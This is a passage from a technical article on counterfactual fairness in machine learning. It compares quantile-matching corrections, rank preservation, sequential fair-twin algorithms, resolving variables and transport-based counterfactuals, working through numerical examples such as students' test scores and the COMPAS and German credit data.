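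A similar test is sometimes possible for a protected attribute, using a characteristic that the attribute does not affect, such as parental income when the attribute is sex. Suppose women from poor families have an average rank of 0.38 among all women, while men from poor families have an average rank of 0.33 among all men. Since sons and daughters are born into much the same families, some of these people would have had a different rank if they had been the other sex. Data can therefore refute the simplest version of rank preservation, which compares each person with their whole group.

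Plečko and Meinshausen's version is harder to refute. If their causal graph includes parental income as a cause of the score, they compare people only with others whose parents had the same income, and the test above no longer applies. Dong and Shen note that their method can test such conditional ranks only if some characteristics remain outside the comparison. Adding more causes to the graph makes rank preservation more plausible but leaves fewer characteristics for testing it.

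### What remains if people would change rank

A quantile correction equalises the groups even if rank preservation is false and people would have held different ranks in another group. Ranks within each group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so mapping them to one target distribution gives every group that distribution.

Plečko and Meinshausen state this as a theorem with two levels of fairness. Population fairness requires that the distribution of predictions would stay the same if everyone's attribute were set to a particular value, while their strong counterfactual fairness requires this of each individual's prediction. A predictor trained on their corrected data satisfies population fairness, apart from errors in estimating the distributions. It also satisfies the strong version if rank preservation holds.

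If nothing else in the causal graph is assumed to affect the protected attribute, setting the attribute to a value gives the same distribution as selecting the people who already have it, so population fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. The fairness guarantee holds in full if the analyst corrects every variable that the attribute affects. If the analyst leaves some mediators uncorrected because their dependence on the attribute seems acceptable, the guarantee covers only comparisons that hold those mediators fixed.

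The running example shows how much individual unfairness a correction can leave. Suppose a predictor reports each person's score, first without correction and then after mapping group 0 onto group 1. The table gives the root-mean-square change in a person's prediction if they had belonged to the other group.

| Correlation r | Change without correction | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 points | 0 points |
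| 0.9 | 67 points | 45 points |
| 0.5 | 104 points | 100 points |
| 0 | 137 points | 141 points |

The corrected predictions satisfy demographic parity exactly in all four rows, but with r = 0.5 the correction does almost nothing to protect individuals from the effect of their group. If r is below about 0.28, the correction makes the typical change slightly larger, because it stretches group 0's scores to match the wider spread in group 1. Even with r = 0.9, about two thirds of the original change remains.

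### Whether the two criteria are basically the same

In "Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity", Rosenblatt and Witter prove one theorem in each direction. The first shows that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. For any given person, the prediction has the same distribution whichever group the attribute is set to. Averaging over the people in a group gives that group's distribution of predictions. Since the noise terms are independent of the attribute, this average is the same for every group.

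Silva accepts this result for the simplest causal model but not in general. A predictor may use characteristics that differ between groups even though the attribute does not affect them. For example, race does not affect where a person was born, so a predictor based only on birthplace is counterfactually fair with respect to race, but it will violate parity if people of different races tend to be born in different places.

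The disagreement is mainly about the opposite direction, whether parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity and define a new noise term u as its output. Because of parity, u has the same distribution in every group, as a noise term must. They then define a second predictor that returns u, so everyone gets the same prediction as before. Changing a person's group while keeping u fixed does not change that prediction, so the second predictor is counterfactually fair in a causal model with u as its noise term.

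An extreme case shows what is wrong with this argument. Suppose a college lists the applicants in group 0 from best to worst and the applicants in group 1 from worst to best, then admits the top fifth of each list. The admission rates are equal, so parity holds. If we define u as an applicant's place on their group's list, the resulting causal model implies that the best applicant in group 0 would have been the worst applicant in group 1. The college would have admitted her either way, so it counts as counterfactually fair under this construction. Anyone who thinks a strong applicant would also have been fairly strong in the other group will disagree, and the construction provides no reason to reject that view.

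Silva calls this error reification, here meaning the treatment of a mathematical construct as a real cause. A noise term in a structural equation is supposed to represent whatever actually produced a person's score. Calculating a number that is independent of the group does not show that the person would have kept that number in another group.

The normal example is a counterexample. Silva's predictor returns each person's standardised score, which has the same distribution in both groups, so the predictor satisfies parity. The woman with 530 receives a prediction of exactly 1. If she had belonged to group 1, her prediction would have been normally distributed with mean r and variance 1 − r². That distribution matches her actual prediction only if r = 1.

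Rosenblatt and Witter anticipated part of this objection. They call their causal model trivial, and they cite earlier work by Nilforoshan and colleagues which found that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness under a specified causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem is correct when the analyst is free to choose the model, because some model always exists in which a given parity-satisfying predictor is counterfactually fair. But counterfactual fairness is only useful as a standard if the causal model describes the people concerned, so the theorem does not justify the paper's title. Silva instead claims that strong causal assumptions can make parity sufficient for counterfactual fairness. For quantile matching, that assumption is rank preservation.

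The two sides also disagree about the order of people within a group. Rosenblatt and Witter compared how six predictors ranked 40 Black men from the law school data. An ordinary regression and two quantile corrections of it put the men in the same order, because a quantile correction preserves the order within a group. Three predictors modelled on those of Kusner and colleagues produced very different orders. Rosenblatt and Witter regard a stable order as more transparent and trustworthy.

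Silva replies that we should expect predictors to disagree when they use different information about a noisy outcome. In samples of 40 Black students from the same data, the regression's ranking was only weakly related to the students' ranking by actual first-year grades. A quantile correction of a prediction therefore preserves one particular predictor's ranking, including its mistakes. This is a good answer to the claim that stability is a sign of fairness, although an applicant might still reasonably want to know why a correction moved her below someone in her own group.

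### Counterfactuals with fresh luck

Generali Lince and colleagues establish an exact link between the two criteria by changing the meaning of the counterfactual. As described earlier, a student in their model keeps her underlying ability, V, but not her luck. To find her counterfactual, the analyst infers her ability from her coursework and gender, switches her gender, and draws new coursework at random from the distribution for students of that ability and gender. A predictor f is then counterfactually fair if and only if, for every ability v and every grade y,

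P(f ≤ y | V = v, A = 0) = P(f ≤ y | V = v, A = 1)

This is equivalent to demographic parity at each level of ability, because a woman's counterfactual record is now a random draw from the records of men with her ability. The analyst can get the distribution of that record from data on those men, and no longer needs to know r.

Overall parity is not enough for counterfactual fairness, as Silva also concluded. Generali Lince and colleagues simulated two groups, with ability raising a feature in one and lowering it in the other. A correction for overall parity matches high values with high values, although people with high values in one group have the same ability as people with low values in the other. This correction removed the overall difference between the groups but left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. Correcting within ability levels removed both, but prediction error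 was about 18% higher.

The result requires that the analyst be able to recover each person's ability. This replaces an assumption about ranks with one about measurement, and the paper acknowledges that bias may persist if the measure of ability still depends on the protected attribute. Anything the measure misses also counts as luck. If it misses diligence, for example, a diligent student's counterfactual self is only as diligent as a randomly chosen student of the same ability.

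Redrawing luck also replaces a woman's real record with a new one even when the analyst leaves her gender unchanged. Generali Lince and colleagues want this because they think a grade should not depend on disturbances such as a distracting neighbour. That seems reasonable for predicting a student's future grades, but it is less suitable for a court that wants to know what a particular employee would have earned.

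Their correction still uses ranks within each gender and ability level, but it doesn't assume that a student would have kept her rank. If luck is drawn afresh in the counterfactual, any predictor that equalises the distributions at each ability level is counterfactually fair, even one that reverses the order within a group. The correction matches equal ranks because that is the most accurate way to equalise the distributions.

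### Reporting a range

Silva recommends reporting a range when researchers cannot defend a single counterfactual value. Rho and colleagues do this for the COMPAS risk score. Their algorithm repeatedly samples causal models that fit the data and a causal graph, calculates the counterfactual effect in each, and reports the interval containing the middle 95% of the results. It assumes neither linear equations nor rank preservation, but it requires variables with a limited number of categories, so Rho and colleagues reduced each variable to two values.

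One question was how a female defendant's chance of a high score (above 5 out of 10) would change if she were male. The answer depends on her current charge and her number of prior offences.

| Current charge | Prior offences | Change in the chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 2 or fewer | +8 to +47 percentage points |
| Felony | 2 or fewer | −6 to +31 percentage points |
| Misdemeanour | More than 2 | −36 to +7 percentage points |
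| Felony | More than 2 | −41 to −2 percentage points |

Two of the four intervals include zero, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain for those women. The other two show the direction but do not narrow the size of the effect enough to be useful. Some models that fit the data give effects outside the 95% interval, so these intervals are not worst-case limits.

A range still depends on the causal graph. The graph Rho and colleagues inferred for race has no causal path from race to the score, so the counterfactual effect of race is exactly zero. They also estimated that non-causal links between race and the score, such as shared background causes, account for a difference of 23 to 28 percentage points. With a different graph, some of that difference could count as an effect of race.

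An analyst who uses quantile matching could vary r and report a range of expected scores, which evidence about the test can help to narrow. Suppose that in each group the scores from two sittings of the test have a correlation of 0.9, and that a person's luck would be different in the other group. Then r cannot exceed 0.9, because luck limits how closely a person's scores in the two groups can agree. If the analyst also has reason to think that r is at least 0.6, the expected score in group 1 for someone with 530 in group 0 is between 560 and 590, which is below the quantile map's value of 600.

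## Correcting mediators one after another

So far, each correction has changed a single number, but most records contain several, and some affect others. Sex might affect a student's school results, and both might affect her score on an admissions test. Plečko and Meinshausen correct such a record one variable at a time, starting with the earliest causes, and apply the quantile map at each step. They call the corrected record the person's fair twin. If rank preservation holds at every step, the twin is the record the person would have had in the reference group.

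### The algorithm line by line

The analyst supplies the data, a causal graph and a list of any mediators to leave uncorrected. The algorithm has seven lines:

1. Set everyone's protected attribute to the reference group.
2. Copy the listed mediators without changing them.
3. Take the other variables that the attribute affects, directly or through other variables, in an order that puts causes before their effects. Carry out lines 4 to 6 for each one.
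4. Estimate how the variable's distribution depends on its direct causes.
5. Find each person's rank among people with the same direct causes, using the person's actual values.
6. Give the person the value at that rank among people whose direct causes match the person's corrected values.
7. After the last variable, return the corrected records.

In symbols, suppose a person in group a has the value v, and c stands for the variable's other direct causes. Write c* for the corrected values of those causes and 1 for the reference group. Lines 5 and 6 are then

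u = F(v | c, a)

v* = Q(u | c*, 1)

The method ranks a mediator using the original values of its causes, then replaces it using their corrected values. For example, it ranks a student's test score among students from her own group with the same original school results. It then replaces her score with the one at the same rank among reference-group students whose school results match her corrected ones.

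Variables that the attribute does not affect, such as age when the attribute is sex, keep their values but still count as causes. A graph may allow more than one order of correction, for example when two mediators do not affect each other, but Plečko and Meinshausen note that every allowed order gives the same result.

Few people have exactly the same values for the causes, so line 4 needs a statistical model. Plečko and Meinshausen use quantile regression forests, which combine many decision trees to find people with similar causes and use the spread of their values as the estimated distribution. *fairadapt* (Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen, 2024) describes software that also offers linear and neural-network quantile regression, a check on how well the model fits, and uncertainty estimates for the results.

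Correcting a fair twin a second time changes nothing, because the twin already belongs to the reference group. A predictor that corrects every record before using it therefore gives a person and their twin the same prediction. The procedure guarantees this even if the twin is a poor estimate of the person's counterfactual.

### Two students who change places

Suppose schooling is an index of school results, and group 1 is the reference group. Schooling is normal with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, but its mean is 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. The test scores follow these equations:

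Group 0: score = 200 + 5 × schooling + noise, with a standard deviation of 40 for the noise

Group 1: score = 250 + 5 × schooling + noise, with a standard deviation of 50 for the noise

Carla is in group 0, with a schooling of 40 and a score of 480. Her schooling is one standard deviation below her group's mean, so her twin's schooling is 50. Group 0 students with a schooling of 40 score 400 on average. Carla scored 80 more, which is two standard deviations of the noise. Group 1 students with a schooling of 50 score 500 on average, and her twin's score is two standard deviations above that, or 600.

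Dina, also in group 0, has a schooling of 60 and a score of 495, slightly below the average of 500 for group 0 students with the same schooling. The table compares the chain of corrections with a quantile map applied to the score alone.

| | Carla | Dina |
|---|---|---|
| Actual schooling and score | 40, 480 | 60, 495 |
| Rank on schooling in group 0 | 0.159 | 0.841 |
| Rank on score among group 0 students with the same schooling | 0.977 | 0.450 |
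| Corrected schooling | 50 | 70 |
| Corrected score from the chain | 600 | 594 |
| Corrected score from mapping the score alone | 583 | 600 |

Dina's actual score is higher than Carla's. She stays ahead if the analyst maps only the score, but the chain puts Carla ahead. Both methods give group 0 the same distribution of scores as group 1, with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 71, so the analyst cannot tell which method is right by comparing the groups' scores.

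The students change places because the noise varies more in group 1. Carla scored two standard deviations above what her schooling predicts, which adds 100 points in group 1 but only 80 in group 0. If the noise had a standard deviation of 40 in both groups, both methods would give Carla 580 and Dina 595.

The methods make incompatible assumptions about rank, as they did for Ana and Beth. Mapping the score alone keeps Carla's overall test rank at 0.68. The chain keeps her schooling rank and her test rank among students with the same schooling, which raises her overall test rank to 0.76.

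If the graph is right, the chain's assumption seems more plausible, because it lets schooling and everything else matter to different degrees in the two groups. In the earlier example of talent and persistence, the chain would give both students the right scores if the records included talent.

In the schooling example, the choice of method usually makes little difference. The two corrected scores typically differ by about 8 points, and the two methods rank about 3.5% of pairs of students in group 0 in opposite orders.

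Neither method avoids the problem of the unknown correlation r, which now arises at each step. Suppose r is only 0.5, both for schooling and for the noise in the score. Carla's expected schooling in group 1 is then 55 and her expected score is 575, while Dina's expected score is 572. The chain's score of 600 is too high for Carla, even though the chain underestimates her schooling.

### Why the order matters

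*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) connects the chain to the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, a 1950s construction that turns one distribution of several variables into another by mapping the first variable, then the second given the first, and so on. The paper's version follows a causal graph and conditions each variable only on its direct causes. Since every step is an ordinary quantile map, an analyst can correct a new applicant's record without recalculating anyone else's.

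Conditioning is necessary to match the joint distribution of schooling and score. Mapping the two separately would give Carla (50, 583). Across group 0, separate maps would reproduce group 1's distributions of schooling and of scores, but the correlation between schooling and score would stay at group 0's 0.78 instead of falling to group 1's 0.71. A predictor that used both variables could still treat the groups differently.

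The order of the steps affects the result. Suppose the analyst thinks test scores affect schooling, perhaps because schools place pupils by their scores. The analyst would then correct the score first and schooling second, and Carla's twin would be (48, 583) instead of (50, 600). Both orders reproduce group 1's joint distribution of schooling and scores exactly, so the analyst has to choose between them using the causal graph rather than the data.

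Plečko and Meinshausen give examples from the COMPAS data, with White defendants as the reference group. One 30-year-old non-White man had one juvenile felony, two other juvenile offences and 15 prior offences. His twin had no juvenile felonies, two other juvenile offences and nine priors. For two other men, the correction reversed which of them had more priors. A man with two juvenile felonies and 20 priors got a twin with no juvenile felonies and 11 priors, while a man with no juvenile offences and 17 priors got a twin with 13.

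A likely reason is that juvenile offences affect later ones in the causal graph, so removing the juvenile felonies also lowered the number of priors. Chance may also have contributed, because the algorithm handles counts partly by random draws. A twin can explain a decision only if rank preservation holds, as Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge. It would be a mistake to tell the first man that he would have had nine priors if he were White.

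### Resolving variables

An analyst may decide that some effects of the attribute are acceptable. In 2017, Kilbertus and colleagues introduced the term "resolving variable" for a mediator whose dependence on the attribute is not discriminatory. Plečko and Meinshausen's example comes from a study of admissions at Berkeley, where women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. If everyone chooses a department freely, an analyst might not want to correct for that difference.

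The same mediator can be resolving for one decision and not for another. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that physical strength might be resolving when an employer hires for a physical job, but not when a college recruits students for athletics training. Fernandes Machado and colleagues cite research on surgery during childbirth. If Black mothers have less surgery because their babies tend to be smaller, a study of whether hospitals discriminate should take birth weight into account, but a study of why the babies are smaller would need to treat birth weight as something to explain.

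Suppose the university treats schooling as resolving. Carla keeps her schooling of 40, and her rank on the test among students with that schooling is still 0.977. Group 1 students with a schooling of 40 average 450, so her corrected score is two standard deviations above that, which is 550 instead of 600. The average corrected score in group 0 is 500, so the half of the original 100-point gap that comes through schooling remains.

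If schooling were the only direct cause of the score, leaving schooling uncorrected would leave the score unchanged. Carla's score rises from 480 to 550 only because the group also affects scores directly.

Sometimes only part of an effect seems acceptable. Plečko and Meinshausen consider a graph in which race affects how heavily the police patrol a person's area, and both race and policing affect the person's prior convictions. An analyst might want to remove the effect through policing but keep the rest. The algorithm can do this by using corrected values in line 6 for the causes that carry an unfair effect and actual values for the others. In the schooling example, a university could similarly correct the effect through schooling but accept the direct effect on scores. It would put Carla's corrected schooling of 50 into group 0's equation, which gives 530.

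| Effect of the group that the university corrects | Carla's schooling and score | Dina's schooling and score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 480 | 60, 495 |
| Only the effect through schooling | 50, 530 | 70, 545 |
| Only the direct effect on the score | 40, 550 | 60, 544 |
| Both | 50, 600 | 70, 594 |

Carla ranks higher only when the university corrects the direct effect, because that correction replaces group 0's noise with group 1's wider noise. The choice of resolving variables can therefore determine which of two people from the same group gets a place, as well as how large a gap remains between groups.

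In linear models, Plečko and Meinshausen reduce the fairness requirement to one equation. Suppose the noise has the same spread in both groups, and a predictor is αA + βS + γT, where A is the group (0 or 1), S is schooling and T is the test score. Moving someone from group 0 to group 1 raises S by 10 and T by 100, of which 50 points come through schooling. If nothing is resolving, the prediction stays the same only if

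α + 10β + 100γ = 0

If schooling is resolving, S stays fixed and T rises by 50, so the requirement is

α + 50γ = 0

As with the insurer who prices by car colour, a fair predictor usually needs a term for the group.

Plečko and Meinshausen present resolving variables as a way to move between competing definitions of fairness. With no resolving variables, predictions satisfy demographic parity. If the attribute affects the outcome only through mediators and all of them are resolving, the correction changes nothing. An accurate predictor is then calibrated, so people with the same predicted probability have the outcome equally often in both groups. Treating the outcome as resolving can lead to a third standard, equality of odds, under which the predictor's error rates are the same in both groups. To choose between these definitions, someone still has to decide which effects of the attribute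 are acceptable.

*Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020) extends the idea to combinations of attributes, such as sex and race. Its equations include a separate term for the combination, so the effect of being a Black woman can differ from the sum of the effects of being Black and being a woman. The method maps everyone onto a single subgroup. It also allows a mediator to be resolving for one attribute but not the other.

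### Why the outcome labels need correcting too

A predictor learns from labels, which are past outcomes such as whether earlier borrowers repaid. Plečko and Meinshausen's algorithm treats the outcome as another variable that the attribute affects, so it corrects the training labels after correcting their causes.

Correcting only the inputs can cause problems when there are resolving variables. Suppose that men earn more than women, and that only salary affects how much a borrower repays. Men are also more likely to own a motorcycle, which has no effect on repayment, and the lender treats ownership as resolving. In its data, the lender raises women's salaries to the corresponding men's salaries but keeps the original repayment records. Among borrowers with the same corrected salary, the women repaid less, because their actual salaries were lower. The predictor no longer has direct information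 about sex, but motorcycle ownership is a clue to it, so the predictor learns to favour owners.

Plečko and Meinshausen give an abstract version. A variable X is half a point higher in one group, and the outcome is half of X plus noise. Correcting X removes its half-point difference, but the original outcomes still differ by a quarter of a point between the groups. A regression then attributes part of this difference to a resolving variable that has no effect on the outcome.

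Such a predictor still satisfies the fairness condition for resolving variables, since a woman with a motorcycle gets the same prediction as a man who has a motorcycle and the same corrected salary. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore propose a further condition, that the average gap between the groups' predictions should be no larger than the gap in outcomes that the resolving variables cause. The largest permitted gap is zero in the motorcycle example, and 50 points if the university predicts test scores and treats schooling as resolving. They describe this condition as optional, but without it an irrelevant variable can stand in for sex.

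They recommend two ways of training a predictor, both of which satisfy the condition when the predictor outputs accurate averages or probabilities:

- Train on corrected inputs and corrected labels.
- Train on the original inputs, including the protected attribute, and the original labels.

With either option, the predictor must receive corrected records when it makes predictions. The second option works because the predictor learns how outcomes depend on group and then treats everyone as a member of the reference group. In the 2019 version of their paper, they warn against mixing original labels with corrected inputs when there are resolving variables.

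An analyst who does not want to choose a reference group can correct the data towards each group in turn. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest training one predictor for each version of the labels and averaging the two predicted probabilities.

### A world without the effects of the attribute

In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) use almost the same calculation for a different purpose. They describe a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, in which sex has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome, rather than estimate what a woman's record would have been if she were a man. People keep their sex in the FiND world, but the analyst replaces every value that sex affects.

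Their main example uses German credit data. Sex and age both affect the size of the loan a person requests and whether they have only small savings. All four variables affect whether the person is a good credit risk. With men as the reference group, the rule for a woman's loan amount x is

p = P(amount ≤ x | her age, woman)

P(amount ≤ x* | her age, man) = p

The first line gives the rank p of her loan amount among women of her age, and the second gives the amount x* at the same rank among men of that age. The rule for savings is similar. For credit risk, the analyst ranks her outcome among women with her age, loan amount and savings, then takes the value at that rank among men of her age with her corrected loan amount and savings. Bothmann and colleagues call the resulting distributions rank-preserving interventional distributions.

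The analyst compares people of the same age because age affects borrowing but sex does not affect age. A 22-year-old woman might request a loan that is large for her age but small among all women. If the analyst ranked her among all women, her corrected amount would be low among all men, and the correction would mix the effect of her youth with that of her sex.

### The residual method

Estimating a full distribution for every age, loan amount and level of savings requires a lot of data. Bothmann and colleagues instead estimate only an expected value for each combination, then rank people by how far they are from it. For loan amounts, their method has five steps:

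1. Fit one model that predicts loan amount from age for women, and another for men.
2. Subtract each person's predicted amount from their actual amount to get a residual.
3. Find the woman's rank by comparing her residual with those of all the women.
4. Find the residual with the same rank among the men.
5. Add that residual to the amount that the men's model predicts for her age.

For example, a 30-year-old woman requests 2,600, and the women's model predicts 2,000 for her age. Her residual is 600, which is at least as high as 80% of the women's residuals. If the men's residual at rank 0.8 is 900 and the men's model predicts 2,800 at age 30, her corrected amount is 2,800 + 900 = 3,700.

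Ranking the residuals of all women together requires less data, but it assumes that residuals have the same distribution at every age. If older women's loan requests vary more, a residual of 600 might be exceptional at 25 but ordinary at 60, yet the method gives both women the same rank. Quantile regression forests can allow for such differences if there are enough data. In the schooling example, the spread of the noise does not depend on schooling, so the residual method gives Carla the same twin as the full algorithm.

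Yang and colleagues also use residuals but carry over the residual itself instead of its rank. Carla's score was 80 points above the average for her schooling, so they would add 80 to the group 1 average of 500 and give her 580. This is the mean shift from earlier, applied at each step. Dina would get 595 and stay ahead of Carla.

To assess a new applicant, a lender using Bothmann and colleagues' method corrects her loan amount and savings, then gives the corrected values to a predictor trained on corrected data. The lender does not need to know whether she will repay. It can also compare this prediction with one from a predictor trained on the original data. Bothmann and colleagues interpret a large difference as a sign that discrimination has strongly affected the applicant. This interpretation is reasonable only if the causal graph is right and all the effects of sex in it are unfair.

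### How the two targets differ

The rule of Bothmann and colleagues gives the same corrected values as Plečko and Meinshausen's algorithm if the graph and reference group are the same, all variables are continuous, and no variable is resolving. Carla gets (50, 600) from both. The results can differ in practice because the estimation methods differ, but the main disagreement is about what the corrected values mean.

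Plečko and Meinshausen imagine changing a person's protected attribute and assume that the person would keep the same rank. Bothmann and colleagues change only the mediators and the outcome, partly to avoid philosophical objections to imagining a change of sex or race. They make keeping people's ranks part of their definition of the fair world, so it cannot be false in the way a prediction about a person can. They accept that no one can identify individual causal effects and call their aim "quasi-individual" fairness.

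This makes the method easier to defend, but it can establish less. Under their interpretation, 600 is Carla's score in a stipulated fair world, and they need a moral argument for preserving her rank. The score she would actually have had in group 1 still depends on r.

The two approaches also differ in which effects they remove by default. Bothmann and colleagues remove every effect of the attribute on the outcome, because they read anti-discrimination law as making the causal path irrelevant. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) note that a modified definition of the FiND world can keep effects that people consider acceptable. That paper and *Privilege Scores* (2025) each use both correction methods to approximate the same FiND world.

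Leininger and colleagues argue that correcting the labels also resolves two well-known conflicts in algorithmic fairness. The first is between fairness measures. Unless predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups, a predictor cannot have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equally reliable positive predictions for both groups. In the FiND world, the inputs and outcomes do not depend on the attribute, so all three can hold. The second conflict, between fairness and accuracy, disappears because the analyst measures accuracy against corrected labels, which contain no group difference for a fair predictor to miss.

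The mathematics is sound, but the conflicts disappear because the analyst has changed the outcomes. Leininger and colleagues say that equal outcome rates are justified if past discrimination and biased data explain the whole difference between the groups. Even then, a lender's losses depend on whether borrowers repay in the actual world, where women may still have the lower salaries that the correction removed. A predictor that is accurate for corrected labels may therefore be inaccurate for actual repayments, so the lender needs to measure its accuracy on both.

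## Ties, categories and several variables at once

The quantile map requires each person to have a single rank, and a yes-or-no variable does not provide one. Suppose 50% of the reference group own their home but only 40% of the other group do. Non-owners fill the ranks from 0 to 0.6 in the other group, but only those from 0 to 0.5 in the reference group. If everyone keeps their rank, one in six of the other group's non-owners would have owned a home in the reference group, but the data don't show which of them rank between 0.5 and 0.6.

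If a share q of the group has "no" and a smaller share q* of the reference group does, the correction has to switch a fraction (q − q*)/q of the group's "no" entries to "yes". Even if rank preservation is exactly true, a "no" only narrows a person's rank to a range, so it doesn't determine which entries to switch. This problem is separate from the unknown correlation r.

### Choosing the one in six

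Plečko and Meinshausen, who use the same percentages, choose at random. Each non-owner has a one in six chance of becoming an owner in the corrected data, so both groups end up with 50% owners. The drawback is that two women with identical records can get different corrected records, and perhaps different loan decisions. Running the program again with new random numbers could swap their results.

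The lottery makes the groups equal, but it also gives more people the wrong value than making no correction would. Of 100 people in the group, 60 are non-owners, and 10 of those would have owned a home. The lottery picks 10 of the 60, but on average fewer than two of its picks are correct. About 17 people therefore get the wrong value, compared with 10 if the analyst had changed nothing.

Averaging treats identical people identically, because every non-owner gets the value 1/6. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that averaging fails when the result must be yes or no. A lender that approves only homeowners can't tell one non-owner from another, so it has to approve all of them or none. The group's approval rate is then either 100% or 40%, while the reference group's is 50%.

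A predictor that has only seen 0 and 1 may also handle an input of 1/6 badly. The analyst can avoid this by running the predictor on both versions of the record and averaging the two predictions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the predictor gives non-owners 0.2 and owners 0.8. A non-owner in the other group gets (5/6) × 0.2 + (1/6) × 0.8 = 0.3. The average prediction is then 0.5 in both groups, but the distributions still differ, since half the reference group gets 0.2 and nobody in the other group does. With a cut-off of 0.25, the lender would approve half of the reference group and everyone in the other. This method suits cases where only the average matters, as it may for a price or a forecast, but it does not give demographic parity.

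The lottery applies only to people outside the reference group. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that this may be acceptable as positive discrimination if the reference group is the advantaged one, because the lottery then only improves people's records. If the reference group is the disadvantaged one, the correction would change one in five homeowners to non-owners in the data. Correcting everyone towards each group in turn and averaging the two predictions spreads the randomness across both groups.

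More detailed data can remove ties. If a record shows only whether a test score was above the pass mark, everyone who passed looks the same, but the scores themselves would separate them. An analyst who has the scores should correct them first and then work out who passed.

### Categories with and without an order

The same reasoning covers ordered categories. Suppose education has three levels, with the shares below.

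| Level | Other group | Reference group | Correction for people at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 30% | 20% | Two thirds stay, one third move to college |
| College | 50% | 40% | 60% stay, 40% move to university |
| University | 20% | 40% | All stay |

Plečko and Meinshausen find these fractions by solving a small optimal transport problem that penalizes a move of two levels more than twice as heavily as a move of one. The problem has a single solution, which matches people in order of rank. Nobody overtakes a person who started at a higher level, but who moves is still random.

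Occupations have no natural order, so the analyst has to invent one. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest sorting the categories by how often the outcome occurs in the reference group. A lender might find that retail workers repay least often, office workers more often and technicians most often. This assumes that the same order holds in the other group. It also makes a person's counterfactual job depend on what the lender is predicting, because switching from repayment to early closure of the account could change the order.

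If the categories have no sensible order, Plečko and Meinshausen give every change of category the same penalty. Suppose the other group is 50% retail, 30% office and 20% technical, while the reference group is 30%, 30% and 40%. With equal penalties, 40% of the retail workers become technicians and nobody else moves. With the invented order, 40% of the retail workers move to office jobs and two thirds of the office workers become technicians. Twice as many people change jobs, now including office workers. Equal penalties can also allow more than one solution. If two occupations are each too common by 10 percentage points and two others are each too rare by 10, every way of pairing them has the same total penalty.

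In *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026) avoid the lottery by representing each person's category as a set of probabilities. A model first estimates the probability of each category from the person's other characteristics, say 0.6 for retail, 0.3 for office and 0.1 for technical. Optimal transport then maps one group's sets of probabilities onto the other's, which might turn these three into 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25. Finally, a rule converts the new probabilities into a job.

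The simplest rule assigns each person their most likely category, here retail. But if retail is the most likely category for everyone, the rule puts everyone in retail, whatever the reference group's proportions. The paper's alternative assigns all the jobs together so that their shares match the reference group's. Apart from ties, each rule gives the same result every time it is run. The drawback is that the probabilities in the paper's formula depend on a person's other characteristics and not on their actual job, so a shop assistant and a technician who are otherwise alike would get the same counterfactual job.

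### Counterfactuals as pairings

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, give a definition that covers both lotteries and exact maps. A transport-based counterfactual model pairs the members of each group with members of every other group, and a person may have several counterparts with different probabilities. The pairing has to satisfy three conditions:

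- The counterparts of one group, taken together, have the other group's observed distribution.
- A person's counterpart in their own group is themselves.
- Pairing group 1 with group 0 gives the same pairs as pairing group 0 with group 1.

The method requires only data on each group, not a causal graph. If the noise terms are independent of the attribute and nothing in the data affects the attribute, the true counterfactuals also satisfy the conditions.

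Many absurd pairings also qualify. Pairing everyone with a random member of the other group does, even though a person's record then gives no information about their counterpart's. De Lara and colleagues prove that any classifier satisfying demographic parity is counterfactually fair under some pairing. This freedom to choose a pairing weakened Rosenblatt and Witter's converse. De Lara and colleagues warn that a company could use it to present a discriminatory classifier as fair, and they expect anyone who uses a pairing to justify it.

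Lotteries cause a further difficulty. De Lara and colleagues call a predictor fair if it gives the same prediction to every pair. In the homeowner example, some non-owners in the other group have non-owners as counterparts and some have owners. Non-owners in the other group must therefore get the same prediction as both owners and non-owners in the reference group, so everyone gets the same prediction and home ownership becomes useless. In practice, De Lara and colleagues train a predictor to minimise

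prediction error + λ × average penalty for differences within pairs

where λ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. This allows the predictor to keep some of the information in the variable, at the cost of some unfairness.

### Mapping several continuous variables

Continuous variables have no ties, but with two or more of them the matching is again not unique. An analyst can map each variable separately, map them one after another in causal order, or find a single map for the whole record. De Lara and colleagues favour the single map and choose the one that minimises the average squared distance between a person's record and their counterpart's. With one variable, this map is the quantile map.

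One example uses body measurements of 247 men and 260 women. Bob weighs 80 kg and is 190 cm tall, and the joint map gives him a female counterpart of 59 kg and 177 cm. Mapping height and weight separately would also give plausible values for each, but in combinations that do not match those of real women.

The students from the earlier example show how much the choice can matter. Carla and Dina are both in group 0. Carla has a schooling of 40 and a score of 480, and Dina has a schooling of 60 and a score of 495.

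| Method | Carla's schooling and score | Dina's schooling and score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate maps | 50, 583 | 70, 600 |
| Schooling first, then score | 50, 600 | 70, 594 |
| Score first, then schooling | 48, 583 | 70, 600 |
| Joint map, original units | 48, 583 | 70, 600 |
| Joint map, both in group 0's standard deviations | 49, 591 | 70, 597 |
| Joint map, schooling multiplied by 100 | 50, 600 | 70, 594 |

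The joint map keeps the total movement small. Like the sequential maps, and unlike separate maps, it reproduces the relationship between schooling and scores in group 1. Separate maps preserve a student's rank on each variable, and sequential maps preserve her rank among similar students, but the joint map does not generally preserve either.

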